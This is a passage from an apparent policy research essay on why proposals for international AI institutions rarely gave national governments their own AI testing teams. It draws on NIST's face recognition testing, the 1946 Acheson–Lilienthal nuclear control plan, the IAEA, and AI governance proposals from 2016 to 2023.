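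The best case against relying on government experts also dates from 2016. The usual argument for giving a task to an agency is that its staff know the subject better than legislators or judges do. Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, thought that this advantage may shrink when a technology is new, because the people who build it may be the only ones able to assess its risks. They are few, and industry will pay a premium for them, so they are least likely to join a regulator at the stage when it most needs their expertise.

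Scherer thought expertise would be especially hard for an agency to maintain in AI, because the dominant approach had changed repeatedly over six decades. Specialists hired for their knowledge of current systems might struggle to assess later ones. He also asked who would count as an expert, since someone with long experience of computer vision might not be qualified to judge a system that processes language. He suspected that in some cases only further development, or even public use, would show which kinds of AI are harmful, limiting what an agency could do in advance.

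These are good reasons to expect a government team to be small and soon out of date, but weaker reasons to rely on outsiders. A ministry that hires consultants or convenes a panel draws on the same few people, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Scherer still saw value in agencies. An agency can investigate on its own initiative, whereas a court depends on the evidence that the parties bring, and he thought agencies had an unparalleled ability to collect and publish information about risk. He proposed an agency for AI, but wanted to regulate indirectly, through differences in tort liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm.

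### Private regulators with a government licence

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments unable to hire the experts could create a market of private regulators that would hire them. Clark worked for OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield held positions at the University of Toronto and OpenAI. Under their scheme, a government decides which outcomes regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Firms that build or deploy AI must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulators compete for customers and work out the technical means of achieving the government's outcomes, and the government can withdraw a licence.

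Clark and Hadfield distinguished this from self-regulation, in which companies choose the goals as well as the methods. They saw governments coming to rely on self-regulation because governments lacked money and technical skill. For example, when European law gave people a right to have some search results removed, Google had to judge the claims itself. By its own estimate, it was evaluating close to 600 a day in 2016.

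As evidence of the difference in resources, they noted that the US National Science Foundation, a major public funder of computer science, spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They called these figures coarse. The comparison shows that a government would struggle to build what Alphabet builds, but testing AI does not require matching a developer's research budget.

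Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that such arrangements have a mixed record. They cited credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as examples of the limits of sharing regulation with private bodies. They were more hopeful about the private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of the British legal profession. They also discussed the risk that private regulators would collude with the firms that pay them or come to serve those firms' interests, but thought a well-designed market might contain it.

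Like California's later licensing law, the scheme needs officials who can judge the licensed bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, makes this an explicit requirement, since otherwise the threat of losing a licence isn't realistic. In its banking example, a government could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit and require licensed regulators to meet it. A government can check this by counting loans, but a threshold for AI safety is harder to enforce because somebody first has to work out how to measure safety. If the private regulators do that, they are choosing the measure by which the government will judge them.

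### Measurement and monitoring inside government

Whittlestone and Clark argued that facial recognition, fake videos, biased software and recommendation systems had caught governments off guard, although the underlying technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade. They thought governments relied mainly on convening experts to learn about AI, and that this was too slow and irregular. They accepted that a panel can be the best source when very little is known or a field has just changed, but said a government often needs continuous information to notice that it should convene one.

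They distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. A government decides what it needs to know, checks whether a suitable tool exists and, if not, gets one built. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to track changes. A single test can show that a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, but it takes repeated tests to show whether an update has made the system worse. This matters because developers change AI systems frequently after release. A government can also compare repeated measures with one another. If it found that AI for attacking computer systems was improving much faster than AI for defending them, it could put more money into defence. AISI's later estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks are monitoring in this sense.

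Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for governments to build this infrastructure in-house:

- The results would be more likely to serve policy, because officials would set the objectives and work closely with the people doing the measuring.
- Government would acquire people who can analyse advanced technology. They could also advise other departments and improve relations with researchers and companies.
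- Government could reuse the tools for new purposes and would depend less on third parties.

The second reason partly answers Scherer. He pictured an agency that has to recruit people who are already experts, while Whittlestone and Clark expected people to develop expertise by doing the work. But people who learn to test AI in government also become more attractive to companies.

They expected a mixture of government and outside work, with government keeping the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes. It could subcontract other tasks, especially those that needed deeper technical knowledge. For instance, judging whether a new research paper is a breakthrough takes more skill than reading the results of an established competition, so a government might define the question and pay researchers to answer it. The smallest version of the plan was extra money for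 teams in existing agencies already doing similar work, and the largest was a new department. Between the two, they suggested a network across government and academia with a central coordinating team.

Their main practical worry was that a government might set up a measurement body that nobody in government used. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a known policy problem and to officials who wanted the result. They listed eight. Six would gather information about the field:

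- which people AI datasets do and don't represent
- how a country's research compares with that of others
- which AI systems do economically important tasks, as a guide to changes in jobs
- how far each industry has adopted AI
- what harm AI systems have caused in the country
- who controls talent, computing power and data.

The other two come closer to testing. Governments could hold competitions, for instance to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems or see what industrial robots can do, and pay for better assessment methods in commercially important areas.

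Much of this is closer to the work of a statistical office than a laboratory, but the wider plan also included government testing. Officials would test deployed systems on existing datasets for bias, lack of robustness and "dual use" capabilities, which can be used for harm as well as good. The results could show whether a system complied with the law, or be used in public rankings that reward the fairest products, much as energy labels reward efficient appliances.

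Whittlestone and Clark predicted that companies would exploit a lack of government monitoring to deploy harmful technology, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. They expected the information gap between companies and governments to grow until some deployment surprised policymakers into passing hurried, badly informed laws. Other organizations would measure AI instead, most likely ones funded by companies and serving narrow commercial interests.

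The first two predictions are hard to assess because several governments set up testing bodies from 2023, and nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The third has partly come true despite these efforts, judging by what Kalkar and colleagues found about the testing market.

### How NIST tests face recognition

Whittlestone and Clark could point to the US government, which already did something like this. In 2019 NIST published a study of more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. The study was part of the long-running Face Recognition Vendor Test. AFCEA, a defence technology association, traces the programme to the Defense Department's work against drug trafficking, in which the government evaluated prototypes it had paid for. NIST later opened the tests to developers anywhere in the world who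 chose to take part.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) describes the procedure, and developers must sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). A developer sends NIST its software compiled and encrypted, so that NIST can run it but cannot easily read how it works. NIST first runs it on a few sample images to check that the output matches the developer's. It then measures the software's speed, carries out the full evaluation and publishes a report.

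Several rules make it harder for developers to cheat or hide poor results. NIST runs the software on its own computers and forbids it to contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests for that developer and deletes the developer's reports. NIST withholds its test images, as Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reported, and the software may not learn from them. Each developer can normally submit only one algorithm every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to keep developers from adjusting their software to the test. A developer can withdraw without a record of its participation only until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

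Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, used this system to test 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from databases that the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already used, and included police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures that officers had taken of travellers at the border. A university could not easily have assembled such a collection, so the government's advantage here came at least as much from its data as from its staff.

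Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, it reports that the photographs show the same person. The software can match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). A false positive may let an impostor through a passport check or put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

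False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False positive rates on the good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The pattern for East Asians was reversed in a number of algorithms developed in China. NIST's summary of the study suggests that the training data might explain this, though the researchers did not investigate causes. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a whole database showed no detectable difference in false positives, so the disparity was not inherent to the technology.

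The study also shows what experienced testers add to a large dataset. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies fixed the rate of false matches and compared the rates of missed matches, whereas a real system applies one threshold to everybody. If the software tends to score photographs of one group as more alike, that group gets more false matches at the same threshold, and a study that adjusts the threshold to equalise false matches will hide the problem. Grother and colleagues also pointed out that critics of face recognition often cited two studies of software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task and needs different algorithms. An official without technical training would probably have missed both points.

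NIST does not test finished commercial products, and many of the algorithms were prototypes, so Grother and colleagues advised anyone who runs such a system to also measure its accuracy on their own images. NIST cannot keep a biased algorithm off the market. It can only publish the result for buyers and lawmakers to act on. The programme continued after the 2019 study, and NIST has since split it in two and renamed it without changing the procedures for taking part.

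### What the proposals still lacked

Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine what was commercially available, and stated in a footnote that governments should not seek "privileged access" to companies' internal information. The NIST precedent went further because NIST's agreement does not require the software to be on sale. Developers were therefore sending a government agency unreleased software before anyone proposed pre-deployment testing of frontier models.

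The difference matters a great deal for a language model, because the version customers get includes safeguards that can hide the model's capabilities. Customers also get it on release day, when it is too late to delay the release.

Whittlestone and Clark mentioned that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging security threats, and that better monitoring could have prompted somebody to audit facial recognition for bias before deployment, but they did not develop either idea into a procedure. Most of the uses they had in mind did not require one. Anyone who buys a face recognition system can check whether it is biased, and the harm from a biased product usually builds up over months of use, which gives a regulator time to react. By contrast, a model that helps people build a weapon could do serious damage before a regulator had finished its first test.

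They were aware of such dangers, and listed AI that can attack or defend other software by itself among the capabilities governments should watch for national security reasons. But they proposed watching it through public research papers, open-source code and, where governments had it, classified data. They also suggested tracking who was using large amounts of computing power, because computing power predicts capability for some systems, such as language models. Both methods can show roughly how fast a field is moving, but not what an unpublished model can do.

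NIST's methods would have needed a lot of new work to fill this gap. In a face recognition test, the tester knows the right answer for every pair of photographs, and the result is an error rate. To test whether a model could help someone break into a network, the tester has to invent the task, decide how much help and computing power to give the model, and judge how far a failure is due to the model rather than the test. Testers can still use NIST's practices of hiding test material, limiting repeated attempts, and publishing results whether or not the developer likes them.

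These authors also said little about international agreements. Clark and Hadfield came closest, because they wanted regulatory markets to operate internationally as well as nationally, but private regulators would do the testing. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to compare the strength of different countries' AI research, which they thought could help international coordination, chiefly by identifying goals that researchers in several countries might pursue together. They did not suggest that a government could use its measurements to check whether another state was keeping a promise.

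NIST already tests algorithms from abroad, including Chinese ones, without a treaty. Developers volunteer because a good result from NIST helps them sell their software. A treaty that restricts AI would have to cover developers who expect a bad result and governments that would rather not know the results.

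## Why did the international proposals leave out government testing teams?

Wilson, Erdélyi and Goldsmith, Kemp and colleagues, and Chesterman did not ask governments to employ people who test AI, and none of them explained why, so any explanation is conjecture. Each may have assumed that a competent state has technical staff, or may never have considered the question. Wilson's cap on dangerous laboratories, for instance, relied on regulators who could oversee the laboratories. That takes technical skill, so he may have assumed the regulators would have it and seen no need to say so.

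In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark asked governments to measure AI, and Chesterman published his plan for an international agency. They all saw the same AI systems, and the same companies were competing with governments for staff. These shared circumstances may have made the idea of government testers less likely to occur to someone, but they cannot have ruled it out. They therefore cannot fully explain why the international proposals omitted government testing teams.

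There are four possible explanations. The authors may have copied older institutions that had no national testers. They may have seen little for a government team to test. They may have looked at states only from outside, as international law does. Or they may have thought that governments could not hire the people needed.

### The institutions the authors copied

Most of the proposals started from an existing institution. Kemp and colleagues borrowed from the IPCC, among others, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a forum that set standards. A panel that summarises science works from published studies, and a standards body works from what its participants contribute. Neither needs a member state to test anything, so an author who starts from one of them may never consider whether governments need testing teams.

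The climate precedent also includes measurement, however. *International AI Institutions* lists the World Meteorological Organization, which monitors the weather and climate, among the models that other authors had overlooked. National weather services make most of the measurements. Anyone who had copied the whole system for AI, and not only the panel that summarises its results, would have seen the need for government staff quite quickly.

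The IAEA is harder to explain this way because it has its own technical staff. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Director General oversees the recruitment and training of inspectors. The inspectors report to the Board of Governors. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but the Board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It also runs eight laboratories at the Seibersdorf research centre outside Vienna, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Was ist die IAEO*.

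IAEA inspectors carry instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. Many of these come from Los Alamos, the American government laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Bob Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist who had worked at the IAEA, started a programme there in the mid-1960s to develop such instruments. Summerscales (2026), who edits one of the laboratory's journals, writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that all IAEA inspectors must still train on them at Los Alamos. The IAEA therefore depends on a national government's technical capacity for its inspections.

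The AI proposals that followed the nuclear example borrowed other parts of it. Nindler borrowed its mission and its link to the Security Council, while Chesterman borrowed its board, its role in emergencies and its database. Chesterman's forensic team was the closest to the technical side, but he proposed no counterpart to the instruments, laboratories or training. Judging by the summary of Nindler's plan, Nindler didn't either.

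### An agency that only inspects

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the first American plan for nuclear control, discussed inspectors in much more detail and concluded that an agency that only carried out inspections would fail. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the United Nations. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The five visited the atomic plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and worked almost full time for seven weeks.

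The consultants first considered a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to check that every country complied. But making fuel for power stations and making bombs involve nearly the same steps most of the way, so if every country may mine uranium and run large reactors, the inspectors have to judge what the operators intend. Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that inspection of this kind could not provide security, mainly because nations with rival atomic programmes would suspect one another and cheat, whatever the inspectors did. They also doubted that such an agency could have the right staff.

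Barnard and colleagues expected the inspectors' knowledge to go out of date. An inspector cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and an operator who means to cheat will hide the discoveries that make cheating possible. The plants that separated bomb-grade uranium at Oak Ridge, for instance, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be huge, but pointed out that no law of nature required it, so an inspector who had learned to look for huge buildings might one day miss a small one. They thought the agency therefore had to know as much as the operators, and could keep up only by doing its own research and development.

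Barnard and colleagues also doubted that good experts would want to be inspectors. They cited an estimate that guarding against theft from a single plant of one type would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would pry into industrial secrets, and their presence would be a constant insult to the host country's good faith. Barnard and colleagues called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

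Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would do all the dangerous work. It would mine the uranium, produce the material that could be used in bombs and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do the rest, mostly under licence, for example making radioactive tracers for medicine. Inspection would be much simpler because inspectors would not have to judge intentions. If anyone except the Authority opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore.

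The Authority would solve the staffing problem too. In the organisation chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants expected an agency that ran reactors and laboratories to attract much better people than one that only policed others. Some of these people would also do the checking. An Authority engineer might visit a licensed power plant mainly to give technical advice, and would notice in passing if anything was wrong. In the functions chapter, the consultants thought this would work far better than any direct attempt to inspect.

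The Authority also needed researchers to decide what counted as dangerous. The consultants relied partly on denaturing, which spoils uranium or plutonium for use in bombs but leaves it usable in power stations. They conceded that new techniques might defeat denaturing, so the Authority would have to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work. They thought an agency deserved confidence only if it was competent to do this. Anyone who sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities in AI models has the same problem, since a model that was safe last year may become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools.

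The international agency would hold all this knowledge. Barnard and colleagues disliked unnecessary centralisation, so they left countries a large field of research, and they required the Authority to keep governments thoroughly informed about its work. But they did not ask each government to have a team that could check what the Authority told it. A proposal that copied their whole plan for AI would have included a strong international laboratory but no national testing teams.

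### What became of the idea

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the research duty and stated it more strongly, saying that the Authority had to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge" to detect misuse (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He added severe penalties for violators that no great power could veto. He also mentioned national atomic authorities, which would be subordinate to the international one where its work required this. He took no position on creating them and left their role to the commission.

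The Soviet Union had been cautiously interested in the earlier report but, according to Summerscales, immediately rejected Baruch's version as an American attempt to stay dominant. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, while the Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Neither government objected in principle to an agency with its own researchers, but that idea was lost when the whole plan failed.

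When the IAEA opened in 1957, national operators ran the dangerous plants and international staff checked them. This was closer to the arrangement the consultants had rejected than to the one they had proposed. The agency did not own the world's uranium. By then people knew that uranium was more abundant than the consultants had believed, and a monopoly on mining it no longer looked workable.

The IAEA's record bears out only part of the consultants' warning. The agency did find inspectors. Its 3,000 checks in 2024 averaged little more than two per site, whereas the 1946 estimate was 300 people for one plant. Either that estimate was far too high or the IAEA checks much less closely than the consultants thought necessary. The comparison is rough, because the estimate assumed that inspection would be the only safeguard. The consultants' fear of secret programmes was better founded. Iran began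 one around the late 1990s, and an opposition group exposed it in 2002. As Wasil and colleagues recount, IAEA inspectors then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The inspectors could evidently recognise a violation once they knew where to look, so they probably had not missed the programme for lack of technical knowledge.

Writers on AI knew about the 1946 plans well before 2023. In March 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, published *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early nuclear proposals meant to help people govern technologies such as AI. They draw nine lessons, on matters such as secrecy, public opinion, muddled policymaking and scientists' influence on policy. None is that an inspecting agency needs its own researchers, although that was one of the consultants' central arguments. Zaidi and Dafoe wanted to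 know how such a plan wins or loses political support, and its staffing hardly matters to that question. The proposed monopoly has attracted more interest. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* turns to it after finding problems with both a non-proliferation treaty for AI and verified restrictions on its development.

### Too many systems, or one that did not exist

Barnard and his fellow consultants could say exactly what the Authority had to control because, as far as physicists knew, nobody could build a bomb or a reactor without uranium. People who wrote about AI before 2023 had no equivalent to uranium. The many systems that existed each did one thing, such as recognising faces or recommending videos, and nobody could test a machine with general intelligence because nobody had built one.

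The proposals are consistent with this, since Wilson, like Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, worried about a future machine, while Erdélyi and Goldsmith had many narrow applications in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe write that AI in 2021 differed from nuclear technology in the 1940s in that private companies were developing most of it, people used it in many more fields, and outsiders would find it harder to verify. They also thought its accident risks were "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". By contrast, any politician in 1946 could picture what an atomic bomb would do to a city.

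Timing may also help explain the omission. When the UK announced its Taskforce in April 2023, a few companies had general-purpose models, and one team could ask each model the same questions about hacking or biology.

Governments already had AI systems to test before then. NIST was testing face recognition software from around the world, and in 2021 Whittlestone and Clark found plenty for governments to measure. But most narrow systems gave governments little reason to negotiate a treaty. A passport gate that misidentifies some travellers harms people at one border, and the country that bought the gate can replace it. The system that worried treaty writers most did not exist yet, so governments could not test it.

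Autonomous weapons are an awkward exception, since Chesterman was already proposing a ban on those without meaningful human control. He did not describe how anyone would test a weapon for such control. A tester could examine the software, but human control also depends on orders and training, which few armies would show to a foreign inspector.

Wilson's treaty is a more serious problem for this explanation. It also covered bioengineering, which he already thought dangerous, and existing laboratories could be inspected. He still did not ask member states to run their own tests, so there must have been a reason other than the immaturity of AI.

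The lack of an object to inspect helps explain why Nindler and Chesterman borrowed so little from the IAEA's technical side. An IAEA inspector measures a known material with an instrument designed for it, but in 2021 nobody could have said what an AI inspector's instrument should measure.

### States seen from outside

International law generally treats a state as a single party. A treaty binds France, for example, and France decides which of its officials will carry it out. A lawyer drafting a treaty on AI therefore has no particular reason to ask who those officials are or whether they could interpret a test result. This might explain why the proposals leave out national testers, but no author gives it as a reason.

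Arms control shows that treaty writers can consider the national bodies that carry out a treaty when they need to. START I, which cut the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, relied on each side inspecting the other. Both countries authorised a national body to carry it out. The American one was the On-Site Inspection Agency, created in 1988 for an earlier missile treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, it trained the inspectors, organised their visits to Russian sites and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. Technical experts also sat with diplomats and military officers on the joint commission that dealt with disputes. This was a well-known precedent for verification by government employees, set decades before the AI proposals.

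The AI proposals also dealt with matters inside states, including Wilson's science courts, Chesterman's ombudsperson, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith's concern for weaker countries. A strict legal rule against considering what happens inside states therefore can't explain why the proposals left out government testing teams.

A looser version of this explanation is still plausible, in which different people wrote about treaties and about government departments. The requests for technical staff in government came from writers on national policy, such as Calo in 2014 and Whittlestone and Clark in 2021. Writers on treaties could leave the staffing of ministries to these colleagues, who said little about treaties. This explains well why Chesterman's proposal differed from Whittlestone and Clark's in the same year. But it rests on a handful of papers, and none of the writers has confirmed it.

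### Scarce and expensive people

Scherer had warned that industry would outbid regulators for experts, and Clark and Hadfield gave government's shortage of experts as a reason for moving the work outside government. But both papers were mainly about national regulation.

Among the proposals for international institutions, only Erdélyi and Goldsmith's emphasized the shortage of technical experts, and it did not argue that governments could never hire them. None of the proposals mentioned considering a government testing team and rejecting it as too expensive.

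Barnard and colleagues discussed recruiting inspectors at more length than any of these writers, but their evidence doesn't transfer easily because they were writing in 1946 about physicists, geologists and engineers for an international agency. They worried that the work would be dull and hostile, and did not mention pay. Their remedy was to make the work more interesting, which costs less than matching a technology company's salaries. If this remedy also works for AI, a government team that designs its own tests should recruit more easily than one that checks developers' paperwork.

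The shortage of testers was real, but it can't have been absolute. AISI has since hired its own, so a rich government could find people once it tried. But it began trying when public interest in AI was unusually high, so nobody can tell from this whether a similar effort in 2018 would have succeeded. Whittlestone and Clark expected staff to learn on the job, so they evidently did not regard the shortage as decisive.

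### How far the evidence goes

The best-documented explanation is that the proposals borrowed from existing institutions. Their authors named the institutions they drew on, and Nindler reused some of the IAEA's wording. But the texts cannot establish that this borrowing caused the omission of testing teams, because the IAEA had laboratories and START had a national inspection agency, and the proposals could have copied those too.

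The second explanation is that there was nothing to test. The proposals' descriptions of AI and their dates support it. It also explains why authors who admired the IAEA adopted its board and mission but not its instruments, which borrowing alone does not. However, it fits Wilson's proposal poorly.

Clark and Hadfield give the shortage of people as a reason, and it is part of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's argument. For the other authors, this explanation is conjecture. Another conjecture is that legal habits led writers to overlook a state's staff, but the texts mostly suggest otherwise. A third, that different people wrote about treaties and national policy, is better supported because it at least matches who asked for what.

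The plans of 2023 allow a partial test of these explanations. The institutions available to copy and the shortage of specialists were the same as before, but capable general-purpose models were now in public use. If earlier proposals left out government testers mainly because there was nothing to test, the 2023 plans should include them much more often. If the habit of copying existing institutions mattered more, the 2023 plans should again be modeled on the climate panel or the IAEA and still not specify who in each government would understand the new institution's findings.

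## What role did the plans of 2023 give to government testing teams?

Most of the scholars and company executives who proposed international AI institutions in 2023 left government testers out of their plans, although capable models now existed. They assigned testing to an international agency, outside evaluators or the developers. The British government decided to test frontier models with its own staff. At a summit in November, nine other countries and the European Union said they also planned to invest in public-sector testing, as far as their circumstances allowed.

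### Plans for international agencies

In April 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist, citing worries about misinformation, cybercrime and new toxins. They wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with the support of governments, large technology companies and non-profit organisations, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*. The agency would convene experts, and one precedent they cited was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which advises states. Such an agency would not necessarily run tests. In slides for a later talk, Marcus added that each country should have its own AI agency too. This was a request for new institutions inside governments, though they would not necessarily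 run tests either.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that projects to build AI systems far more capable than any that then existed would probably need an international authority like the IAEA. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then do the same by law or policy. National testers might therefore have been a step towards international ones, but Altman and his colleagues did not say who in each country would do the work.

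The authority that Altman and his two colleagues proposed would have covered only projects above a high threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted developers below it to be free of licences and audits, which they called burdensome. Everything OpenAI was selling in 2023 fell below the threshold, and the authority would have had nothing to test that year. A capability threshold is also hard to apply, because somebody must test a model to find out which side it falls on. Computing power is easier to use, since an outsider can estimate it without examining the model, and the three hoped that tracking it would make their plan workable.

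*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among four possible bodies. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Hadfield, who with Clark had earlier proposed licensed private regulators.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the science, as the IPCC does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.
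- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would give more countries access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, so that they could work on reducing the risks.

The Commission would have had little research to review. Ho and colleagues pointed out that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. They suggested that the Commission could hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. The Safety Project would have produced its own evidence, because its research could include ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. But Ho and colleagues feared that it might not get enough access to models and that safety researchers might do more good by staying at the companies, concerns that apply equally to a government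 team.

The Governance Organization could carry out audits and evaluations, either independently or with industry groups. The mildest option Ho and colleagues described was for states or developers to report on themselves, as states do under the Paris climate agreement. Under another, an organisation like ICAO would check whether each country had adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforced them. The most intrusive option was to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the IAEA's example. For agreements between rival states, they expected monitoring to depend on negotiated inspections. They thought it unlikely that a state could rely on its own technical capacity to observe others, for instance by satellite, which arms-control specialists call "national technical means".

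Ho and colleagues expected international standards to save national regulators some of the work of deciding which safety rules they needed. They wanted the new organisation to help countries set up regulators, but did not propose that those regulators test models. They said the UK's Taskforce, still in an exploratory phase, might grow into a multilateral research effort or even develop frontier AI. This was a reasonable reading in July 2023, because the government had first announced the Taskforce as a way to help the country adopt safe AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement. Ministers renamed the Taskforce only in September, to make its role in evaluating risk explicit.

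### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave national governments much more to do. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each country's own regulator dealt with the companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Countries in the scheme would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell them specialised chips. The paper's models were ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The Task Force examines both a country's rules and whether its authorities carry them out effectively.

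A state's ability to regulate AI would thus affect its trade. Trager and colleagues also explicitly assumed that countries with advanced AI had already begun to build regulators, which earlier authors may have assumed without saying so. They recommended that other countries get support to build their own.

Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system in which a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the training method, the data and the hardware. The developer or a third party would then evaluate the model for risks. The regulator would have the technical ability to check that the developer had used the declared hardware, and it would control access to the finished model. Trager and colleagues therefore wanted the regulator to have in-house technical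 capacity for checking computers and paperwork, but left model evaluation to others.

The plans of 2023 favoured national regulators over international inspectors for a practical reason. A country whose companies lead in AI fears that foreign inspectors will take secrets home, and some states may join a monitoring body to obtain them. A domestic regulator reduces that danger and can respond faster when a company breaks a rule. The secrecy argument also supports national testing teams, since a tester with deep access to a model learns more that could leak than someone who reads a licence application.

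Trager and colleagues thought that only large industrial states such as the United States and China could reasonably be expected to build highly capable regulators. A smaller state could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its territory. International staff would do the technical work, and the state would impose any penalties. This would save each state the cost of its own agency and of protecting sensitive data, and would apply similar standards everywhere. They cited Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company. He said a notice that the owner had inspected the lift might not have "the same credibility" as one from the lift company. The same objection applies to a developer evaluating its own model, and their licensing system would allow developers to do that.

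International help could also build national expertise. After a 2016 ICAO audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training on site, and three other countries donated courses. Yet Trager and colleagues suggested that the staff of their proposed organisation might serve limited terms, with regional quotas. That would make the organisation more representative, but its testing team would keep losing people who had learned the job.

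*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) kept the idea of certified national regulators and combined it with export controls, so that a state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

Other authors again used the climate panel as a model. The review *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, for a global scientific body to advise governments. Bak-Coleman and others wanted a panel with enough leverage to persuade companies to share data. Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep a register of important AI systems and a database of incidents, and publish an annual report. As the review summarizes them, these bodies would collect and assess information, and none would employ people to test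 models.

### Proposals for Britain

British policy groups asked more directly what the government itself should know. In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark. The institute argued that the government needed its own monitoring system because companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI, for instance, had left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

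The institute recommended starting immediately with small pilot projects. The government could keep a public record of harms from AI, track the use of computing power, and ask leading developers to report when they began large training runs. The institute also suggested that a central regulator might deal directly with the developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), because having every sector's regulator assess the same model would be wasteful.

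Companies would still have supplied much of the information. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted the benchmarks, or standard tests, that companies used to measure their models. A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, and few standard tests covered bias or wider effects on society. One remedy was for governments to help shape the benchmarks and encourage companies to publish their results. The institute also described a form of government testing after release, in which a regulator inspects a system already in use to check whether it complies with a particular law.

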